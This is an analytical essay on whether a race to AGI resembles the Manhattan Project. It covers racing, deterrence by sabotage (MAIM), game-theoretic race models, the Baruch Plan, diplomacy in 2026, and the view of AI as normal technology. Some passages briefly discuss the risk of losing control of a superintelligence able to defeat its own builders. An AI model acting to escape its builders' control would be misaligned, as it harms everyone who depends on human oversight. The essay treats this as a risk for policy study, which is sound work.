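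Another objection is that AI has too many civilian uses to belong to the state. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* points out that every tank and missile depends on electricity, which began as a private technology and is still mostly produced privately. The same is true of steel and computing. Governments kept their military superiority by buying these technologies, often without being the largest customer.

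Aschenbrenner replies that civilian industries have often grown out of military projects. Nuclear power followed the bomb, and Boeing used what it had learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner. Today Boeing sells stealth fighters only to the government and civilian jets to anyone. But airliners and fighters are separate products, while a single AI model might both draft contracts for a law firm and look for weaknesses in a power grid. Officials would have to keep the best models from the public, at great cost to the economy, or release them with restrictions that users might get around. Aschenbrenner's promise of later civilian benefits also depends on officials declaring the emergency over, which they may be slow to do.

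Private companies also hold the expertise and capital for AI. In 1942 the government created the atomic industry and paid for its factories, whereas an AGI project would start with an industry that already has the researchers, chips and customers. If the government seized the companies, it would get their buildings but could not make the researchers do their best work. The usual proposal is a partnership, and the Manhattan Project itself relied on contractors such as DuPont. But a government that depends on a company's knowledge has less power over that company, even if the contract puts officials in charge.

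The government may even end up with less control than it had before. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that AI companies use comparisons with the Manhattan Project to get unconditional government support. Once AI becomes an arms race, anyone who wants to restrain the companies looks unpatriotic. The institute adds that national monopolies do not necessarily make a country more competitive. The risk of losing control is greatest under proposals like the commission's, which offered companies money and priority. A government could reduce that risk by demanding something in return, such as access to the models, security inspections or the right to halt a training run.

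An elected government also answers only to its own voters. Most of the people an American superintelligence would affect live in other countries and have no say in who becomes president. They have little reason to see the White House as a more legitimate owner than OpenAI, and their governments have more reason to fear it. Aschenbrenner's alliance of democracies and his offer to share the benefits partly address this concern. But he would still put the United States in charge and ask other countries to give up their own superintelligence projects in return for an American promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them.

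## The case that no single developer should have AGI alone

Some writers doubt that any nuclear power would rely on the American promise in Aschenbrenner's plan, and they think no country, company or person should be in a position to make it.

People who argue that no single developer should have AGI alone share the belief that drives the race, that AGI would give one party decisive power. If so, that party's rivals have strong reasons to stop it before it succeeds. Nobody has shown that any party could be trusted with so much power. Brockman and Sutskever insisted in 2017 that no single person should control OpenAI's AGI, and this view extends their demand to companies and governments.

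The argument about rivals applies even if the developer is trustworthy. A government with the best intentions would still frighten other countries if it alone had AGI, because they could not be sure of its intentions or its successor's. The case against a single developer is compatible with several alternatives. Countries could agree that nobody will build AGI, they could build it together, or they could reach it at about the same time so that each can check the others.

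### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman grant two assumptions behind the case for the United States racing to build superintelligence, and argue that if both are true, racing is self-defeating. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and put their own survival first. The case for racing needs both, because the United States could tolerate losing if the winner gained no such advantage, and its rivals might not be racing at all if they didn't reason this way.

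Three dangers follow, and a state would have to survive all of them to win.

The first is war. If Chinese leaders believe that an American superintelligence would neutralise their nuclear deterrent, they have to treat the project as a threat to China's survival and act before it is finished, because on that belief they could do nothing afterwards. An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, but they might think a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, using hackers or conventional missiles, less dangerous than permanent subjection. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race in which the countries that fell behind regularly went to war. This is modest evidence, because players lose nothing by starting a simulated war.

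The leader might still escape attack, but that would not strengthen the case for racing. Rivals might see no reason to attack if they do not understand superintelligence, but then they are not racing towards it. To keep its progress secret, the leader would have to hide enormous data centres, their power supply and the movements of its researchers. Rivals might also hold back because they expect to win, but then they must be close behind, which leaves the leader no spare time for safety.

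The second danger is losing control of the system. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they point out that a system that improves so fast would be hard to control, and that one able to defeat any army could also defeat its builder's. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that racing makes safety research less useful. Much of that research consists of tests for dangerous abilities, which are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when a model fails them.

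The third danger is to democracy, because whoever controlled the system could overpower the rest of their own country. To prevent this, its builders would have to make it refuse illegal orders, as soldiers should, and decide which principles outrank its operators' instructions. A democracy needs time and open debate to settle such questions, which a hurried, secret project would not allow. The United States might therefore lose the democracy it set out to protect, even if it built AGI before China.

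This argument is strong against anyone who believes that the winner of a race to AGI will dominate the world. It is much weaker against someone who expects AGI to bring a large but temporary advantage, since rivals would then have less reason to attack and the builders would have more time to keep control. It also does not by itself show that a state should not race, because a rival might race anyway.

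### Whether rivals can trust each other to hold back

Katzke and Futerman use an example to show why a government might build superintelligence even though it could kill everyone. In the example, American officials think they would have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence. They also think there is a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not, which they consider equally bad whether or not China keeps control of it. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he discussed the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

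Governments are unlikely to be so selfless, but they may not need to be. Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a "trust dilemma", in which each state wants to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs to one state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

In this game, a state does better by matching its rival, whereas in the better-known prisoner's dilemma it does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10*q* for holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, for racing. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%. With payoffs like these, an agreement could work even if inspectors missed some violations.

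The result depends on racing alone having a low payoff. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would have to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. At 10 or more, no degree of confidence would be enough. Advocates of racing and advocates of restraint therefore disagree mainly about whether winning alone would be better than nobody winning.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because a lead may not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers, racing still does as well as restraint if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races.

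Their case for restraint therefore depends on two further points. Cooperation brings its own benefits, such as shared safety research. Restraint by one state also makes its rival less likely to race, while announcing a race gives the rival a reason to join. In 2025 they thought neither the United States nor China was truly racing to AGI yet, partly because governments were spending relatively little on frontier AI and researchers still moved freely between countries.

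A treaty would also need inspections. These often fail because an inspection thorough enough to prove that a country is complying may expose its military secrets. Arms control works best on weapons that inspectors can easily tell apart from civilian technology and that the economy does not depend on. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy relies on superintelligence yet. They concede that this would change if developers could train such a system across many small sites or with far fewer chips.

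A more immediate difficulty is that inspectors could count the chips in a data centre but might not be able to tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one. AI companies train commercial models in the largest data centres, and a superintelligence might be the next version of an ordinary product. A treaty would probably have to limit all very large training runs, which would cost the economy more than a ban on one military project.

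### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that states will threaten to disable any rival AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. They want to turn these threats into a stable system, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), that does not rely on trust.

A state that saw such a bid would start with mild measures and escalate if they failed. It might secretly spoil training runs, then hack openly, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. States would discuss in advance what would provoke an attack, above all fully automated AI research, known as an intelligence recursion. They would avoid fortifying their own data centres in ways that looked like preparation for a bid, and would eventually agree to inspections.

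The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, however, a state acts before its rival's project is finished, rather than threatening to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They hope that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to verifiable agreements.

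Critics doubt that anyone could tell when a rival had gone too far. A missile launch is unmistakable, but companies automate their research gradually, and no single step seems to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours stopping the development of superintelligence, adds in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that AI abilities advance together. A company that trains a model to write better software also makes it better at AI research, and cannot fully predict how good it will become.

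Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation on their own is a clear enough line, and that deterrence often works with vague ones. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. This example supports their argument less than it seems to, because everyone would notice if the grid went down, while a foreign intelligence service might not be able to tell whether people were still directing a rival's research.

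This difficulty of seeing what a rival is doing is the main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). MIRI also calls the plan circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to use threats to get inspectors into a rival's data centres, but a state needs inspectors there to know when to carry out its threats. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would cause panic and mistakes in any race to superintelligence. They also cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to notice and respond. If it took only days or weeks, states could choose an earlier point at which to respond. But a faster recursion would make deterrence less reliable, and rivals would need it more because the leader would gain a larger advantage.

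Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it. Developers can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only 11% of those it could have. In tabletop exercises, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and both kept going more slowly. Researchers at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argued that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try.

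Hendrycks and Khoja say the threats would be useful even against a state determined to go on, because it would have to spend money and effort on protection and might choose safer research methods to avoid provoking an attack. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race. But to stop a determined state, rivals would probably have to threaten things it valued more than the project, which would bring them closer to war.

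The critics' most serious worry is war. In 2018 the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China could risk nuclear war even by hacking a data centre. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American domination instead, and that the United States could exploit this preference by fortifying its data centres, hiding its progress and promising massive retaliation. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear red lines.

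Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that its rivals would consider attacking it even if no one had proposed MAIM. They are right that their proposal does not create the danger. But a published doctrine might lead more officials to see an attack as normal and justified, and some of those officials would be acting on bad intelligence.

Even a successful system might not last, because better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers do the same work without giant data centres. MIRI would draw the red lines much earlier, around chip factories and large concentrations of chips, which are easier to watch. That would prevent advanced AI altogether, but it would also mean giving up some of its benefits. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats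 of preventive war.

### The "suicide region"

Fear of retaliation helped restrain the nuclear powers. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that fear of an AI catastrophe would not restrain states racing to AGI. Tan makes this argument, which first appeared in December 2025, by comparing two simple calculations.

The nuclear one concerns a state thinking about a first strike. Let *p* be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *V* the value of doing so, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of attacking. The expected value of the strike is

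*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

If the state waits, peace continues, which counts as zero. Striking is therefore worthwhile only if *V* is greater than

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*

With *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, *V*\* is about 12 if the strike has a 90% chance of success, and 910 if it has a 10% chance. An arsenal that will probably survive an attack therefore raises the threshold for justifying a first strike about 75-fold. More destructive weapons also raise it.

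In the AGI race, *V* is the value of having AGI first, *p* the chance that the AGI is safe, *D* the damage to each state if it is not, and *I* the cost of deploying it. Deploying first has the same expected value as before. But a state that waits no longer gets peace. Its rival deploys an equally risky AGI, so waiting is worth −(1 − *p*)*D*. The catastrophe appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, and the threshold falls to

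*V*\* = *I* / *p*

With the same numbers, the lower threshold is about 1.1 when the AGI is 90% likely to be safe, and 10 when it is 10% likely to be safe. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. In the riskier case, a state that values AGI at anything between 10 and 910 expects to lose by deploying it, but to lose more by waiting. A worse catastrophe widens the region because it raises only the upper threshold.

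The whole difference between the two cases comes from the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway, with the same risk. It is easy to see what happens without it. If the chance that the rival deploys is *r*, waiting is worth −*r*(1 − *p*)*D*, and the threshold becomes

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*

When the AGI is only 10% likely to be safe, the threshold is 10 if the rival is certain to deploy, 100 if the rival is 90% likely to deploy, and 460 if the chance is 50%. Even a small chance that the rival will hold back therefore restores much of the restraint. Tan defends the assumption that the rival is certain to deploy by modelling a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it unrealistic that any country would be certain to race whatever its rivals did. However, being dominated by a rival has a value of zero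 in the model, the same as peace, so the model leaves out one strong reason to race.

If a state believes that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, it has more reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks its AGI is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 80%. Deploying first then seems to cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. In this model, that reduction outweighs the cost of deploying, so the state would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it, and the people most afraid of catastrophe have the strongest reason to race. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic reasoned much like such a state.

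Tan considers several remedies. Inspections would calm the early stages of the race, but a state that learned its rival was about to finish might rush out an unsafe system. A limited AI disaster would slow developers down only if it led governments to change the rewards. A regulator could make developers post a deposit they would lose if they deployed an AGI without a safety certificate. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice the damage a global catastrophe would do to each state. Nobody could pay that much, but a smaller deposit would help.

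The remaining remedy is to share the prize. If the loser is sure of a fraction *S* of the value of a safe AGI, being first matters less. To stop states from deploying before it is in their joint interest, *S* has to be at least

(1 − *p*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *p*)*D*)

The loser's share would have to be nearly as large as the winner's: 48% when the AGI is 90% likely to be safe, and almost 50% when it is 10% likely. The loser would also have to believe in advance that it would receive this share. Few governments would believe such a promise from a rival with sole control of AGI, which is an argument for sharing control as well as profits.

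### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States offered to share control of atomic energy. That January, the United Nations General Assembly, in its first resolution, created a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons. Acheson and Lilienthal led the work on an American proposal, and Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas.

Their group thought that inspections alone would fail, because a country needs uranium and many of the same plants whether it wants electricity or bombs, and inspectors would have to guess its intentions. The group proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run all the plants that could make material for bombs. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research. Any national enrichment plant would break the rules, so inspectors would no longer have to judge motives. This was a clever way to avoid unclear red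 lines, which are now a problem for MAIM. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries so that nobody could seize them all.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch added punishments for violators and a rule that no country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape them, then presented the plan on 14 June 1946. The United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had, but only after the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out how to enforce the ban, and the veto would stay. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet consent the plan could not take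 effect.

Each side had proposed a sequence of steps that left the other exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own work while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was making any. Baruch's position on the veto made agreement even harder, because the United States could usually count on a majority in the UN.

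A better sequence might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and Soviet scientists started their first reactor on 25 December 1946, days before the vote. The US Navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini during the talks. Neither government acted as though it preferred a world without atomic bombs to having them itself, so the two were probably not in a trust dilemma that better inspections could have solved.

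An agreement on AGI made before anyone had it would have one advantage over the Baruch Plan. Nobody would have to surrender a monopoly, so the question of who disarms first would be much less acute. But an AI authority would have to control chips and data centres that private companies own and hundreds of millions of people use, whereas the authority proposed in 1946 would have taken over a small industry that governments had created for war.

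### The diplomacy of 2026

On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera (2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Like the Baruch Plan, his proposal is global and calls for an independent body. But Baruch spoke for the only country that had the bomb and brought a detailed plan of prohibitions and penalties, while Guterres can only urge governments to write such a plan.

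The United States and China have promised less, although they have more power to restrain the race. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account was that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

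None of this would stop either country from building AGI alone. The incident channel is closer to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, than to the Baruch Plan. But if an AI system broke into a foreign network by accident, a quick explanation over the channel might keep the other government from treating the break-in as sabotage.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose an AI arms control treaty. They argue that American companies would obey it because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They also argue that China, which is behind in AI, would gain by slowing everyone else down. They point out that Germany violated the Treaty of Versailles without serious consequences, and that the Soviet Union had a poor record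 of keeping arms control agreements. They would rather deny China advanced chips and develop AI as fast as possible.

The Soviet record is a good reason not to rely on promises, but it also shows that large violations can be hard to hide. In 1983 American satellites found a radar station at Krasnoyarsk that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. A huge data centre is easier to find than a secret laboratory, though harder to interpret than a radar. If China wants AGI mainly for the power it would bring, Dodge and Hochberg are probably right that it would cheat. But if it mainly fears that the United States will get AGI first, their policy of racing ahead would give it more reason to hurry, steal or sabotage.

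## The case that AGI is not like the bomb

Some political scientists and computer scientists think AI resembles electricity more than the atomic bomb. They reject the assumption that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others, which most writers who worry about a race to AGI make, whether they favour a treaty, sabotage or racing ahead. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, meaning that people use it throughout the economy for many different things. Countries grew richer and stronger by using it in factories, homes and armies, not by being the first to generate it. If AI is similar, power will go to those who apply it well, who may not be those who build AGI first.

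Amadori and colleagues group such views under the "replacement doctrine". Its adherents expect AI to take over much of human work, or in some cases nearly all of it, but they do not expect it to produce a weapon that lets one state prevail over the rest.

### Electricity as the precedent

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) analyzes how general-purpose technologies affect military power. Such a technology keeps improving, has many uses across industries, and brings its full benefits only when people change other things to suit it. For example, early factories drove all their machines from one steam engine, through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came after owners rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor. The atomic bomb required no comparable change in the rest of the economy, and a small unit with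 modified bombers could use it as soon as it was ready.

Ding and Dafoe conclude that general-purpose technologies change military power broadly and slowly, and that part of the effect is indirect, because a more productive economy can make more weapons of every kind. For example, the main electrical inventions date from the 1870s and 1880s, but armed forces took decades to adopt them in wireless telegraphy, searchlights, submarine engines and the control of guns.

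Russia was early to use electricity in war but gained little from it because its electrical industry was weak. Its military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but the country took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. Britain therefore got much more military use out of electricity. This is a single case, and Russia had other troubles in those years, so it illustrates the theory but doesn't prove it.

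Ding and Dafoe wrote partly to dispute scholars who expected general-purpose technologies to spread quickly and close the gap between leading and lagging countries. They think a country with a strong civilian industry can stay ahead for a long time. The United States might therefore gain a lasting advantage from AI, but that advantage would come from its engineers, power stations and thousands of firms, not from one company finishing a few months before its rivals.

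In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding applies the argument to whole economies. He asks why some states were more successful than others at adopting new technologies at scale, rather than which state introduced them first. He told the South China Morning Post in early 2026 that a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades would decide the technological contest between the United States and China, according to the excerpt in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026). A government that believed him would spend less on reaching AGI first and more on training ordinary engineers. Ding and Dafoe note that the United States gained more productivity from computers than its industrial rivals, partly because its universities adapted better to the demand for computing skills.

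### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue more broadly that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, not something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They offer this view as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

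In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, training a new language model is invention, building a better legal research tool with it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Each stage has its own delays. In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks of not replacing it.

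A better model does not remove these delays, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have slow effects even if its abilities grow quickly. They expect the same of AI that improves itself, because many of the limits on its power come from institutions, laws and the physical world, and it cannot overcome those limits by redesigning itself. If they are right, the first developer of AGI would have to wait years for most of its effects, like everyone else.

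Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far surpass people at some of the skills a would-be conqueror needs. They predict that it will not do meaningfully better than trained teams with simple software at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, objected that there is no reason evolution would have made people as good at forecasting as it is possible to be. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability depends on tools, including AI, so people will improve as AI does. This is a fair reply as long as people using AI still do better than AI alone.

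Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with their critics at the AI Futures Project mostly about what holds AI back. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is the world's slowness to change, while the AI Futures Project thinks the systems aren't yet capable enough. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that limits like the world's slowness no longer matter.

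Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument where AI needs other people's cooperation. An AGI could rewrite a hospital's software in an afternoon, but it could not make the staff trust it or change the law on who may prescribe drugs. Their case is weaker where the developer can act alone. An AI company can use its own model for AI research without persuading anyone else to adopt it, so slow adoption is not a good reason to doubt that AGI would speed up AI research. It is a better reason to doubt that the company's country would soon become much richer or better armed.

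### What each difference does to the developer's power

A country can't make an atomic bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan write that this physical bottleneck made it possible to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, though doing so still took a treaty, an inspection agency and decades of diplomacy. The core techniques of AI are well known, and Kapoor and Narayanan think other states can match the best systems within months. A contributor to Lawfare, a website on national security law, adds that rivals copy, reverse-engineer and distil AI models (train their own models on the originals' answers) so readily that racing ahead often speeds up the rivals' progress. This weakens the claim that the first developer would be alone with AGI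 for long, although anyone who copies a model still needs chips to run it.

The bomb had one function, and a state could get its full value without sharing it. An AI developer that keeps its model to itself gives up most of the income, and one that sells the model shares the benefits with its customers. Customers also switch models often, which makes it hard for a developer to turn an early lead into lasting control of a market. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the most popular model on the programming tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. However, AGI's many functions could include weapons, and a developer that cared more about power than income could use it for hacking or weapons research and sell nothing.

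In the Manhattan Project, the government was the only investor and the only customer. The historian Adam Tooze argues in a column published in Chinese by Caixin, *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), that AI came out of private companies and the same commercial logic as search engines and online advertising. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Private development partly strengthens the developer's position, because a company owns its AGI, whereas Oppenheimer never owned a bomb. But it also makes the company depend on investors who expect growth and customers who can leave, so its chief executive may be unable to stop development even if they want to. A country also does not necessarily control AGI just because its companies build it first.

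An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point says the Manhattan Project's scientists worked in "monastic, state-imposed isolation". By contrast, AI companies release their products to the public, and some publish the models themselves. The Trump administration encourages open-weight models to get other countries to adopt American AI before Chinese AI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes two experts who find "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to releasing such a capability to everyone. A developer that releases its best model gives up much of its advantage over other users, including its rivals. It also decides when millions of people get something dangerous, which Gibbons compares to a president's sole authority. But companies can use a model privately before they release it, or never release it, so outsiders may underestimate how far ahead they are.

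An atomic test is also hard to hide. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet bomb. Some senior American officials still refused to believe the Soviets had tested one until they saw more intelligence. The Modern War Institute expects no equivalent of the filters for superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people might not know whether someone had built AGI even after it happened. If AI progresses gradually, there may be no day on which the leader becomes dominant, and rivals can follow a step behind, but they can't respond to a lead they don't see. Hiroshima showed other countries that the American bomb worked. A state that kept its lead in AI secret could not use it to threaten anyone, because nobody would believe it had that power.

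### What researchers have learned from the nuclear comparison

Nuclear history can still be useful to people who study AI, despite these differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, using terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation" together with "artificial intelligence". She kept works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions, and found others in their reference lists. She excluded works that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

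The 43 works cover the early years of the bomb, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. Critics often object that AI is too different from nuclear weapons for such lessons to apply, but Hatz finds that the writers mostly use the comparison in ways that do not require the two to be very similar. They borrow concepts such as deterrence to analyse rivalry between states, and they treat past policy failures as warnings. Because serious people once proposed international control of atomic energy, the comparison also makes equally ambitious proposals for AI easier to discuss.

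One work concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals would reject any AI agreement that locked in one country's lead. It contrasts the plan with the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other. Many authors consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but most stress that software is much harder to monitor than uranium.

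Hatz recommends that researchers keep examining the comparison critically, since policymakers use it anyway. She also notes that AI is changing so fast that by the time researchers finish studying the most relevant part of nuclear history, a different part may be more relevant.

She selected works that drew lessons from nuclear history, so it isn't surprising that her review shows the comparison is useful to the people who use it seriously. The review does not show that whoever builds AGI first will gain decisive power, and none of the three uses depends on that claim. For example, someone who expects AI to spread like electricity can still learn from the failure of the Baruch Plan.

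### How the Manhattan Project framing steers policy

Politicians use the comparison less carefully. Examples include the commission's recommendation, the energy secretary's "Manhattan Project 2", and a Department of Energy post, reported in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, that said "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN". Gibbons writes that analysts have compared AI to at least fifty other things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, but that the nuclear comparison has become dominant.

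Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks analysts have neglected three parts of the comparison: who has command and control, how nuclear safety compares with AI safety, and what it means to call AI a Manhattan Project. She still sees some value in the comparison because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. Her priority is giving the US government the space and time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI.

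The Manhattan Project is a poor model for a government that needs time. Groves's job was to deliver one product as fast as possible, and work continued at full speed even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. An AI programme on the same model would have no single product and no clear end. The Lawfare article points out that a race implies a finish line, while countries go on accumulating dangerous AI abilities indefinitely.

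Comparing AGI to the bomb may also lead officials to expect one decisive event and neglect harm that builds up slowly. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst moments of the arms race. If AI is more like electricity, the government's most valuable work may be training engineers, protecting hospitals from hackers and updating old laws. This work would be harder to fund than something described as a Manhattan Project.

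### Who gains from the comparison

Critics charge that people compare AI to the bomb because the comparison brings them money, recruits and deference. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then the head of the AI data company Scale AI, told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the advertisement as part of a long campaign by technology executives. The investor Marc Andreessen appealed to the fear of Chinese dominance in an essay against AI safety regulation. Altman had invoked the Manhattan Project to help recruit researchers to OpenAI. The AI Now Institute charges that the comparison is also used to win government support.

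Experts profited from the danger of nuclear war too. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) discusses the historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name. In Wilson's account, experts at universities and think tanks advised the government, publicly campaigned for arms control and privately worked for weapons makers. They gained money and power from all of it. So people may benefit from warning about a weapon as well as from building it.

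Tooze thinks the comparison flatters its users in another way, by casting AI executives as "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls". He sees greed, junk bonds and financial engineering instead. He also finds the comparison too comforting, because people have so far survived the nuclear arms race.

A motive for believing something is not evidence against it. Szilard also wanted government money, and he was right about fission. Not everyone who makes the comparison profits from it, either. MIRI wants to stop the development of superintelligence altogether, and Aschenbrenner's Project would take away much of AI companies' independence. A better test is whether people accept the parts of the comparison that go against their interests, such as government ownership. An executive who cites the bomb to get funding or avoid regulation, but wants to keep the company private, has not taken the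 comparison very seriously.

Some people also have an interest in calling AI normal. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, says he can understand treating AI as normal and letting Nvidia sell powerful chips to China. Nvidia would gain from that, as would any company that wants to avoid a licensing system. Interests on both sides are a reason to check each claim, but they don't settle which technology AI resembles.

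### Chips and hacking

Defenders of the comparison have a good reply, which is that AI does have a scarce physical input. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues (2024) compare advanced chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. Chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, so governments can control them in a way they cannot control data or algorithms. Chips also go out of date within a few years, while plutonium lasts for thousands, so a country that loses its supply of chips soon falls behind.

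Sastry and colleagues themselves point out limits of the comparison. Chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. And if someone releases a trained model, others can copy it and use it without the chips that trained it, which they could not do with a bomb. Kapoor and Narayanan accept export controls on chips as a modest measure, but they think the controls do little to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

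Even if chips are as important to AGI as fissile material was to the bomb, the companies that make chips and the governments that can block their sale might have more power than a developer that has to buy them. The scarcity of chips is better evidence that a few countries will dominate AI than that whoever builds AGI first will.

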